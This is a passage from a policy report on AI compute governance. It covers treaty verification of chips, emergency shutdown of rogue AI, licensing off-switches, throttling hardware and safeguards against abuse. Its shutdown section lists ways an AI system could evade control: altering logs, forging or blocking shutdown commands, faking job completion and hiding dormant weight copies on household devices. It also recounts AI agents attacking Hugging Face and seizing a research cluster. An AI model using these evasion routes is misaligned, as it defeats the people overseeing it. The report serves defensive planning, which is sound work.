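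Whistleblowers can report things that cameras can't show. If each of 500 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the probability that at least one would do so is more than 99%. With 20 people, it is 18%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a state would select loyal staff and threaten their families, so the 99% figure is too optimistic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a large secret network would require technicians to visit tens of thousands of nodes, and that the organisers could never be sure of every technician's silence. This argument is persuasive for a network of that size but much less so for a single site with 1,000 chips.

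Inspectors can interview researchers and engineers separately and look for contradictions, or for skilled people who have stopped publishing and can't say where they work. Intelligence agencies can also recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the target state's consent. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and other governments may not believe its claims unless it does.

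Suspicions raised by any of these sources could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site that the state hasn't declared. The state may refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. When the evidence is unclear, they suggest increasing the pressure gradually, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to closer inspection, a temporary halt at particular clusters and partial penalties.

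### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers, so that one layer might catch a violation that another misses. They treat satellite images and other open sources as supplements. The table's middle column is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | Use against undeclared chips | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Can show that declared chips have not moved | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
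| Devices that read network traffic between chips | Little, since someone must install them | Needs development, but could be added to existing chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Can expose extra computers in a declared building | Needs development, and separate trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Can reveal a secret site | Ready |
| Interviews | Can reveal a secret site | Simple, with precedents |
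| National intelligence | Can reveal a secret site without the state's consent | Already in use |

States could use the three layers that could find a secret site sooner than the others, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. The technical layers may eventually be more exact, but they mostly apply to chips inspectors already know about.

*Mechanisms to Verify* gives similar estimates. Physical inspections need no new technology, and a chip registry could be ready in less than a year. Secure location checks built into new chips are at least two years away. A sealed security device added to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres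 within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes involves installing special hardware in those data centres, which inspectors can do only in the ones they know about.

### Finding chip factories

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. An undeclared factory would force them to search again, because it would supply chips that no inspector had counted.

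Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. They depend on ASML's lithography machines, on high-bandwidth memory from three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and on TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. A secret factory would need substitutes for all of these. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a factory for frontier AI chips today without being noticed, because the building would be too large and the process too complex.

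The best way to detect a new chip factory is probably to track the machines that go into it. ASML knows where it has delivered its extreme-ultraviolet machines, and inspectors could visit each one. The machines also need regular servicing and spare parts, so an order for parts from an unexpected place would be a warning. Memory and packaging suppliers could also report unusual orders.

A restarted factory would be harder to spot from above than a new one because the building is already there. But its power use would rise, and deliveries of gases, chemicals and blank silicon wafers would resume. Inspectors could leave cameras inside, seal the lithography machines or remove a part they need to run. These are inferences from how factories work, and none of the main verification papers sets out a tested procedure for detecting or preventing a restart.

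These checks become less reliable as forbidden runs need less compute. A state that needed only a few hundred chips could make them slowly in a small factory, or use older machines and accept slower chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible eventually, though they think hidden data centres of the same strength would be harder to find.

### Halting chip production

The draft treaty would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. If all production stopped instead, inspectors would only have to confirm that the factories were idle. They wouldn't have to count output, check claims about defective chips, follow each new accelerator to a data centre or examine new designs for hidden flaws. The existing stock would also shrink as chips wore out.

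A halt to chip production might give states more time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The later the weaker rival secretly resumes work, the faster it can catch up, because it has more chips. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years in. In Gan's example, monitoring good enough to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or almost 32 months if its cost is halved.

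The exact figures depend on assumed national interests and on compute doubling every six months, so they are not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and a halt in production would remove its cause. A halt would not affect chips that a state had already hidden, and it would be very expensive. Factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and other computers, so governments would have to stop that production too or keep inspectors in the factories to tell the chips apart.

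### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspections follow much the same steps. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then regularly check these declarations with measurements, surveillance and examinations of each facility's layout. Baker and colleagues based their scheme on one the agency uses. They also answer the worry that declaring data centres would give an enemy a list of targets, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

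The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. Nuclear material emits detectable radiation, whereas a chip in a warehouse looks much like any other computer part. Millions of AI chips were in private hands before anyone proposed counting them. A cluster can also switch from lawful to forbidden work in minutes without any visible change. Finally, the number of chips needed to train a given model falls several times a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Uncounted chips that are too few to matter when the treaty begins may therefore be enough for a forbidden training run three years later.

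NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply the counting and capping of arms control to AI, because it sees AI as a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that a chip count can show what the chips are for. It is a weaker objection to counting itself, because inspectors would count inputs such as compute and chip factories, and NIPP describes the rivalry as a competition over those inputs.

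In 1963, the nuclear powers failed to agree on a complete test ban. According to War on the Rocks, they compromised on a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections. If states refused inspectors for an AI treaty and relied on satellites, they would probably have to make a similar compromise and leave out data centres below about 10 megawatts.

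## Shutting down or slowing computation in an emergency

Finding a forbidden cluster, or an AI system acting outside its permitted environment, is only useful if somebody can then stop it. To do that in an emergency, someone has to notice the problem, identify who or what is behind it, have the authority to act, get a command to the right hardware, and confirm that the computation has ended.

An AI system can resist at every step. It can act faster than the people responding, and it may already be inside the computers they rely on. The examples below are inferences from how each step works.

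| Step | How an AI system could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Do its work inside approved jobs, or alter the logs |
| Attribution | Act through stolen accounts, so that the trail leads to a person or a state |
| Authority | Spread before the people who can order a shutdown agree to do so |
| Command | Block or forge the message, or run on machines that never receive it |
| Confirmation | Leave a dormant copy, or fake a report that the job has ended |

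The steps can also fail through ordinary mistakes, as they did at OpenAI around the Hugging Face attack, when staff let a suspicious run continue and later overlooked a copy of the model that was still in use.

### Deciding who is responsible

Attribution matters because the right response to an attack can depend on who or what carried it out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

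The players wanted incompatible responses depending on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If it was an AI system, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. An AI system that left false evidence of Chinese involvement could therefore turn the two governments that most needed to cooperate against each other.

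Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they doubted that the US government could carry out a large shutdown, and they wanted to know which systems it could turn off separately. Many said that if a rogue AI had spread as far as the scenario assumed, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

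The exercise is better evidence of how people would reason in such a crisis than of how the crisis would go. Its designers assumed that the agents would spread worldwide, and by RAND's count only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials.

### Accounts, network cables and power

The narrowest measure is to stop one job or close one customer's account. This takes minutes and does not affect other customers, but an AI system with stolen passwords may be using several accounts, and an agent with administrator access could restart a job that staff had stopped.

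Operators can disconnect a whole facility from the network without first finding the job responsible. This ends attacks on outside computers and stops the weights from leaving over the network. The model can keep running inside the facility, where it may interfere with other machines, but investigators can also observe it there.

Cutting the power stops everything in the building, including other customers' work. Disconnecting the site from the grid may not be enough because large data centres have backup generators, and someone has to shut those down too. The model's weights remain on disk, so it can run again once the power returns.

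Opening a circuit breaker by hand doesn't depend on software that an AI system might control, whereas a breaker operated over a network can itself be attacked. Some of the RAND players raised this problem and suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines. But all these measures require whoever controls the building to cooperate, which a state that is breaking a treaty won't do.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

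An authority may have no way to send an "off" command to a smuggled chip in an unknown building. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a deadman's switch, which stops the chip unless it receives a new licence at regular intervals. An owner who blocks the authority's messages only makes the chip stop sooner.

The quickest way to introduce such licences would be to change the firmware and use the security hardware that chips already have. Petrie helped propose this approach in earlier work but warns that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might defeat it by breaking a single component.

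Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days, for example, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt lawful work. But a model's weights can leave a data centre within hours over a fast connection. Hourly licences might stop an escape in progress, but any outage at the licensing authority would stop lawful computing within the hour. Licences therefore suit slower problems, such as diverted chips or a long forbidden training run, better than a sudden escape.

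### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie's newer design removes the single point of failure. It puts the thousands of security blocks described earlier as a possible meter throughout the chip, and each one controls a small but essential function, such as a circuit that sends data left or right. The blocks work independently of one another:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
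2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, and the chip sends it to the authority, probably through the owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the licence is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
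5. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the function it controls until it receives a new licence.

The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence twice. The chip stores only the public key, so an attacker who opens it finds no secret that could be used to produce new licences.

Attackers normally need to find only one weakness, but with Petrie's design they would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, because a few faulty circuits can ruin a computation. A laser or voltage pulse that makes one block skip its check would have to work thousands of times. The most common tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the tiny features of modern accelerators.

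An AI system without a laboratory would have more reason to attack the authority. If it stole the signing keys, it could license any chip that accepts them, and if it destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends secure backups, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign together. Choosing those parties is a separate political problem.

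The design also aims only to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Its main adversary is a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and Petrie treats a state as a harder case. Unlocking two chips would not matter for this goal, but it could be enough to run an escaped model.

The blocks check whether a chip has permission to run, but not what it is running. A rogue model in an approved data centre would use its owner's licences, so the authority would have to detect it, refuse the next licence and wait for the current allowance to run out. Cutting the power, even briefly, could shorten the wait, because every block would restart with an allowance of zero and the chips couldn't resume work without the authority's approval.

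Petrie argues for the design by reasoning from known components. The blocks would take up little of the chip, and designers could put them where there is slack in the signal timing, which should limit any loss of speed. Only a detailed simulation or a test chip could confirm that.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

An official who isn't sure whether an AI system is dangerous may hesitate to shut down a chip that many people are using. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes slowing the chip instead, by as much as the suspicion justifies. This would give investigators more time, or force the operator to switch to a weaker model that needs less computation.

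Most hardware controls are designed to stop a person who shouldn't have the chip. Ma and Forzani treat the AI model itself as a possible insider threat. An honest employee may have started the model and given it wide access, which it could use to run programs, rewrite its own low-level code and interfere with the operating system. They therefore put the controls in circuits that software can't reach. They assume that the attacker may have physical access to the chip but that nobody can alter its circuits.

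The controls restrict the supply of data to the chip's processing cores. Much of that data comes from the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the cores share. A language model uses the cache differently when reading a prompt, many tokens at once, than when writing an answer, one token at a time. The table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting tested.

| Change to the chip | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
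|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache replies limited to an eighth of the usual rate | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the cores' local memory cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |

An operator who wanted to slow both kinds of work would have to combine controls. Other programs on the same chip would slow down less. Ma and Forzani tested six, including scientific and graphics software. Restricting the cores' local memory slowed only one of them by much, but turning off some of the cores slowed nearly everything.

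These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, and they cover inference, not training. Each control would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number on such a chip, and should cost almost no speed while inactive. Once triggered, the controls took between 5,000 and 80,000 clock cycles to have a steady effect. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.)

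A model might try to rewrite its code to suit the slower chip. Ma and Forzani think it would gain little because the programs they simulated already adapt well to the available hardware. That is plausible, but they have not tested it against a model trying to get around the limit.

The larger difficulty is triggering the slowdown, because the proposal leaves the detection of dangerous behaviour to other researchers. It suggests either a detector on the chip, which would need advances in understanding how models work, or a signed command from a trusted authority. An AI system could try to block that command, and if it succeeded, the chip would keep running at full speed. Combining the proposal with licences might work better, because chips would then slow down by default when a licence expired.

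Slowing a system also doesn't stop it. After an 80% cut in speed, an AI system with five times as many chips could do the same total work. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. At a fifth of the speed it might have taken ten, giving OpenAI more time to notice, but only if the speed of the models limited the agents. Throttling would hardly delay a theft of weights, because copying a file needs very little work from an accelerator.

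### Copies on other chips

Every measure so far depends on some connection between the authority and the hardware. The authority can close an account only if the provider cooperates, and can cut the power only if it knows which building the chips are in. A licence or throttle works only on chips that contain the necessary circuits or firmware. A deadman's switch could stop a smuggled chip even if nobody knows where it is, but it would have no effect on older accelerators or gaming cards that were made without the switch.

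Even a small gap in coverage is enough for an AI system to run many copies of itself. Epoch AI could not confirm the owners of about 4.5 million of the world's frontier AI chips. If a system could use 1% of them, and each copy needed two chips, it could run more than 22,000 copies. Most of those chips probably have ordinary owners who would cooperate, so the practical problem is reaching every owner before the system moves again.

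A copy of a model stored on a disk uses no computing power, so there is nothing to switch off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting their emergency measures, it reassembles and restarts the model. However slowly it ran, the model could then learn from its failed attempt.

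Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops a system from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. If the authorities restored networks and power after containment alone, the system could act freely again. Replacing all the affected computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the system was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

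### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher's framework covers only incidents in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. When regaining control would be impossible, a response plan can't help, so governments have to make such incidents less likely beforehand, for example by protecting infrastructure. For other incidents, the response depends on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

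In an adversarial incident, where an AI system deliberately resists, the authorities should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the system is no longer a threat. An accidental incident can happen without any system intending harm, for example when many AI agents react to one another faster than people can intervene. Automatic circuit-breakers suit this kind of incident. They would work like those on a stock exchange, which halt trading when prices fall too fast and let it resume soon afterwards.

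| Class | Extent of the response | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, an international response | Emergency shutdown orders, division of national networks, controls on compute |
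| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and industrial production | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting of cross-border links |

Gruetzemacher expects the step from Class 0 to Class 1 to be abrupt. A system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably not stopped at two or three. The best time to act is during what the framework calls the self-exfiltration window, when a capable system has just become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify. This is also when officials are likely to have the least evidence that the danger is real.

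At the other extreme, a Class 2 shutdown could affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher wants extremely reliable confirmation of the threat before anyone orders one, but concedes that such confirmation may not come quickly. The classes help governments decide in advance who may authorise what, but they don't resolve this conflict between speed and certainty. The framework largely leaves detection and verification to others, and nobody has tried it in a real incident.

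Circuit-breakers should also disconnect by default if someone compromises them. Petrie's blocks follow this principle because they stop without a licence, but a throttle that waits for a command does not. Disconnecting by default also makes false alarms and broken equipment more disruptive.

### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers what the United States could do if an AI system were spreading around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. It covers only measures with global reach that one country might carry out alone and at short notice.

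The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that can produce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The strongest effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met.

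The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to keep copies of an AI from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examines three methods. The first is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes used to direct data, but many of these companies are outside the United States.

The second method is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Its 13 root servers are run by twelve organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States, so this method is the easiest to organise. However, stored copies of the addresses would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

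The third method is to disconnect the physical links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet, and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some. All three methods would badly disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. They would also leave existing copies running, and people would have to find and remove those copies without using the internet.

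The last option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue system and delete them. These tools are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, and considers both kinds more useful for neutralising a rogue system than for containing it.

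Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably once a rogue AI has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. That conclusion depends on severe assumptions, including that the AI can survive without human maintenance. It also doesn't cover local measures. Vermeer expects that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably work better where the authorities can identify specific targets.

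## Preventing abuse of the controls

An authority that can switch off a rogue AI system's chips can also switch off a political opponent's. How much harm an authority could do depends on the control. A data centre's own limit on outgoing data gives officials no power over the owner. A chip registry can't stop a computation, but officials can use it to identify whom to pressure. A remote off-switch gives whoever holds the keys direct power over every chip it can disable.

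### Coercion and repression by governments

A government that licenses chips could refuse to renew an ally's licences during a trade dispute, or those of a newspaper that runs its own models. The threat alone might be enough to put pressure on them. If licences last only a few days, an owner who offends the government could lose the use of its chips within a week.

Most of the proposed safeguards rely on law. Sastry and colleagues want legislation to limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand and from whom. They also want judicial review, internal inspectors, public reports and a review of the rules at least once a year. They would reserve preventive controls for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that states could even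 write protections against abuse into their constitutions. But legal safeguards protect people least in countries without independent courts, where governments are also more likely to abuse the controls.

Designers could therefore build some protections into the chips. One option is to leave out the off-switch and use the hardware only to prove facts about a computation. The owner would know which claim the chip was being asked to prove and could refuse to prove it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this would give states no coercive power they don't already have. That seems slightly too optimistic, since a government can threaten to imprison an owner who refuses, and reliable proof makes that threat more effective.

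Aarne and Petrie also describe chips that would always run any computation in a small enough cluster, regardless of later rules. They compare this guarantee to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. The guarantee would also sometimes protect the wrong users, because a cluster small enough to be exempt could be large enough to run an escaped model.

A harmless control can become abusive through later updates. David Dalrymple's original design for guarantee processors, the sealed second processors that would monitor AI chips, would have blocked any future update that made chips report to an authority. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Programmers would need an exact definition of "reporting" and would have to get the software that enforces the ban right the first time, because nobody could change it later. A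 simpler rule would allow updates only to loosen restrictions. This would protect owners from new demands, but a regulator couldn't respond to a new danger or force owners to fix a security flaw.

### Licensing that protects large companies

A start-up may be unable to afford the audits and security measures that a training licence requires, while a company with thousands of employees can easily afford them. Large companies also employ many of the experts on whom a regulator depends. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, warn that companies may attempt regulatory capture, which means influencing a regulator to serve the industry it supervises.

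Customer checks create a more direct conflict of interest, because some cloud providers rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. A provider could delay a rival's application or learn its plans. Licences built into chips carry a similar risk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for licensing under a company's own policy as well as under national law, so a chip maker could in principle withhold licences from a customer designing a rival chip. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote on the rules for everyone's chips.

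The main safeguard is a threshold high enough to spare small users. Sastry and colleagues calculated in early 2024 that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, far beyond the budget of any university laboratory. They also estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so rules for those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

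A fixed threshold gradually stops exempting smaller companies. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, then in two years a threshold set at today's largest run will cover companies that use a sixteenth as much compute as the leaders. Rejected applicants therefore also need a quick appeal to somebody outside the regulator, since a start-up can run out of money while it waits.

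### Exposure of private and commercial data

Regulators can't check customers or training runs without collecting information that might leak. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, describe a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. When a foreign customer trained a large model, the cloud provider would report the expected compute, the start and end dates, and whether the customer had suffered security breaches. A thief who obtained these reports would know which developers had weak security and when their next models would be ready. A competitor could also use the compute figure to estimate the cost of matching the model.

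The best protection is to give the regulator only the fact it needs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how guarantee processors might do this. Suppose a developer has to show that a run on four groups of chips stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP:

1. The processors count the operations behind each intermediate result and sign a receipt for it.
2. They pass the receipts on with the results and add up the counts, which come to 2, 2, 3 and 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
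3. One processor compares the total, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the limit.
4. It signs the statement "below 10²⁵ FLOP" and sends the regulator nothing else.

Several yes-or-no answers can still reveal a secret when combined. A regulator that could ask about any threshold could narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range with ten questions. To prevent this, the law would have to fix the questions in advance.

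The method also works only for facts that a program can calculate. Nobody can define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to certify that a model is safe, so a person may have to read the detailed records. The developer could let an inspector read them in a supervised room without taking anything away. Ansari doubts that any design can combine perfect privacy with perfect verification.

### Theft of keys and malicious updates

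The chip maker's key for signing firmware might be even more useful to a thief than the regulator's licensing key, because new firmware could change the rules the chips follow. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) warns that an attacker might steal the firmware key or get an employee to plant a backdoor. A malicious update could disable the off-switches or trigger them in millions of chips at once.

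An AI system might get a request approved without stealing a key if it controlled the network on which officials review requests, much as OpenAI's agents gained control of a research cluster in July 2026. It could show the officials false evidence and wait for them to sign. A signature proves that somebody used the key, but not that the person understood the request. Requiring five signatures instead of one adds little protection if all five officials rely on the same false report, so each would need separate evidence and separately built signing equipment.

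Open designs make it harder to hide a backdoor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a guarantee processor whose design anyone could examine. Aarne and Petrie think subtle weaknesses could survive even public examination, and mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival states could instead design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another. If they couldn't cooperate, each of two blocs could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. But a bloc that had hidden a flaw in its own processor could use that flaw to lock the other bloc's chips.

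Somebody also has to check that factories follow the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest detailed testing of about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be only about 10%.

### How approval by several parties would work

Requiring several parties to agree before the controls can be used would protect against both a thief with one key and a single abusive government. Sastry and colleagues compare the idea to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. This approach uses the same kind of digital signature as Petrie's licences, but each party has its own private key and matching public key.

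For a new rule or a large training run, approval might go as follows:

1. The participating states choose the approvers, say five governments, and decide how many must agree.
2. The manufacturer stores the five public keys and the required number in each chip during assembly.
3. Someone submits a request that specifies the chips, the permitted action and an expiry date.
4. Each approver examines the request and the evidence on its own computers.
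5. An approver that agrees signs the request with its private key. The signature is valid only for that exact text.
6. The chip checks the signatures and counts how many different approvers have signed.
7. If there are enough, the chip carries out the request. Otherwise its existing rules stay in force until they expire.

If k of n approvers must sign, a thief needs k keys to forge an approval, and n − k + 1 approvers can block an approval by refusing to sign. If three of five must sign, both numbers are three. If all five must sign, a thief needs every key, but any one government has a veto.

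Such a veto can make the rules looser or stricter, depending on what chips may run by default. If chips may run anything the approvers haven't agreed to forbid, the government least worried about the risk can block new restrictions. If chips may run only what the approvers have agreed to allow, the most cautious government can block everything.

### When one party refuses or does not answer

A chip can't distinguish a refusal to sign from a broken connection, because the signature is missing in both cases. Aarne and Petrie propose that each set of rules should expire after about three months, so that owners have to install the latest version. If the approvers couldn't agree on the next version, every chip would lock when the current one expired. A government could demand concessions in return for its signature. If it had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, it could disable only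 its rivals' chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to make extending the old rules easier than adopting new ones. All approvers would have to sign a new set, but a majority could extend the current one. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority isn't completely safe either, since two of three approvers could withhold an extension to put pressure on the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

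They also use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement. Let W be the value of winning an AI race relative to keeping the agreement, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. The agreement holds if

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, it holds as long as p is below about 74%. These values are assumptions, but the model shows why compromised controls are so dangerous. A state that had unlocked its own chips while its rivals' chips were still restricted would have a much higher p. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce automatically.

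### Why no working system exists

The cryptography already exists, but no group of governments controls an AI chip in this way. Ansari gives the idea the lowest of four feasibility ratings and knows of no prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the approvers, how they would manage their keys, how long a chip should wait for a missing signature, or how much the process would delay a training run. The approvers would also need to know enough about a run to judge its risks, but developers want to keep those details secret.

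The number of signatures could also be a problem. In a rough calculation for his off-switch, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials couldn't review them individually, so they would have to approve general rules and let software sign the licences, and an attacker could then target that software.

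### The objection from chip-importing countries

A country that imports chips that a foreign government can switch off has to trust that government not to shut down its banks and hospitals. Even identity checks have caused resentment. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron that American plans for cloud reporting could "reinforce American dominance". Three American companies held about two-thirds of the cloud infrastructure market at the time, so a customer would find it hard to avoid an order from Washington to cut it off. Countries without their own AI data centres would have even less influence over the rules.

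Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected details with one another. Cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had reported. National reporting answers much of the objection to identity checks, but not the objection to an off-switch.

Importing countries could also become approvers, with smaller states sharing a vote as a bloc. But a vote without a veto wouldn't protect a country if the others voted together against it, for example to slow down a type of model used mainly in that country. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, but smaller states probably couldn't get one.

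A more promising safeguard is to let any one of several governments license a chip. An importer that had quarrelled with Washington could then get its licence elsewhere, and its chips would stop working only if all of those governments refused to license them. But one careless or hostile government could keep a dangerous cluster running.

States could also rely on inspections instead of remote shutdown. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and can't switch off their reactors. Importers would probably find inspections easier to accept, but there would still need to be a way to stop a state that ignores the inspectors.

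Supporters add that governments worried about AI will impose some controls anyway, and that shared controls would be fairer than American export bans. If chips kept a model's weights secure, a leading state might also be willing to give other countries permanent, private use of its best models. Despite these advantages, an importer might still prefer today's system, in which it at least controls the chips once they arrive.

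### Protection from abuse and speed of shutdown

Requiring more signatures for a shutdown order makes abuse harder, but it also slows the response to an emergency. If five governments each have an independent 95% chance of answering within an hour, there is a 77% chance that all five will answer in time and a 99.9% chance that at least three will. The real figures would be lower, because the governments would also have to agree, and an AI system might interfere with their communications.

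For licences that owners must renew, the effect of extra signatures is reversed, as this comparison for five governments shows.

| Rule | Governments needed for a shutdown | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can order a shutdown | 1 | One government or thief can stop everyone's chips |
| All five must order a shutdown | 5 | One government can prevent a necessary stop |
| All five must sign each renewal | 1, by refusing | One government can hold the others to ransom |
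| Any one can sign a renewal | 5, by all refusing | One government can keep dangerous chips running |

Refusing a renewal also takes effect only when the current licence expires, which could give a rogue system days to act under Petrie's proposal.

A compromise would be to require fewer signatures for smaller interventions. One government might be able to pause a single data centre for 24 hours, while a longer or wider shutdown would need three of five signatures. The pause would end automatically unless the other governments extended it, and the law would have to stop the first government from ordering another the next day. A thief with one key could still do some damage, but much less than if that key could shut down every chip.

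The right of appeal would also have to differ from one problem to another. If the authority suspects that a 100-day training run is illegal, it usually has time to hear the developer's case before stopping the run. If a model is copying itself out of a data centre, a court can only review the shutdown afterwards.

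## Which controls address which failures

A control that works well against one failure may do nothing about another, or even make it more likely. The table below rates fourteen controls against the eight failures. The ratings are this report's judgement. "Direct" means the control would prevent or expose the usual form of the failure. "Partial" means it covers only some routes to the failure, or needs another control to be useful. "Worse" means it makes the failure more likely or more damaging. The ratings assume that each control already exists and is installed wherever its design requires, so they don't reflect how soon it could be ready.

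| Control | Escape | Resource acquisition | Training beyond a limit | Dangerous use | Diversion | Concealment | Inability to stop | Abuse of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Direct | Partial | None | Partial | None | Worse | Partial | None |
| Monitoring of use | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None | None | Partial | Worse |
| Internal compute accounting | None | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | Partial | None |
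| Customer identity checks | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | Worse |
| Training thresholds | None | None | Direct | Partial | None | None | None | Worse |
| Metering | None | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | None | Worse |
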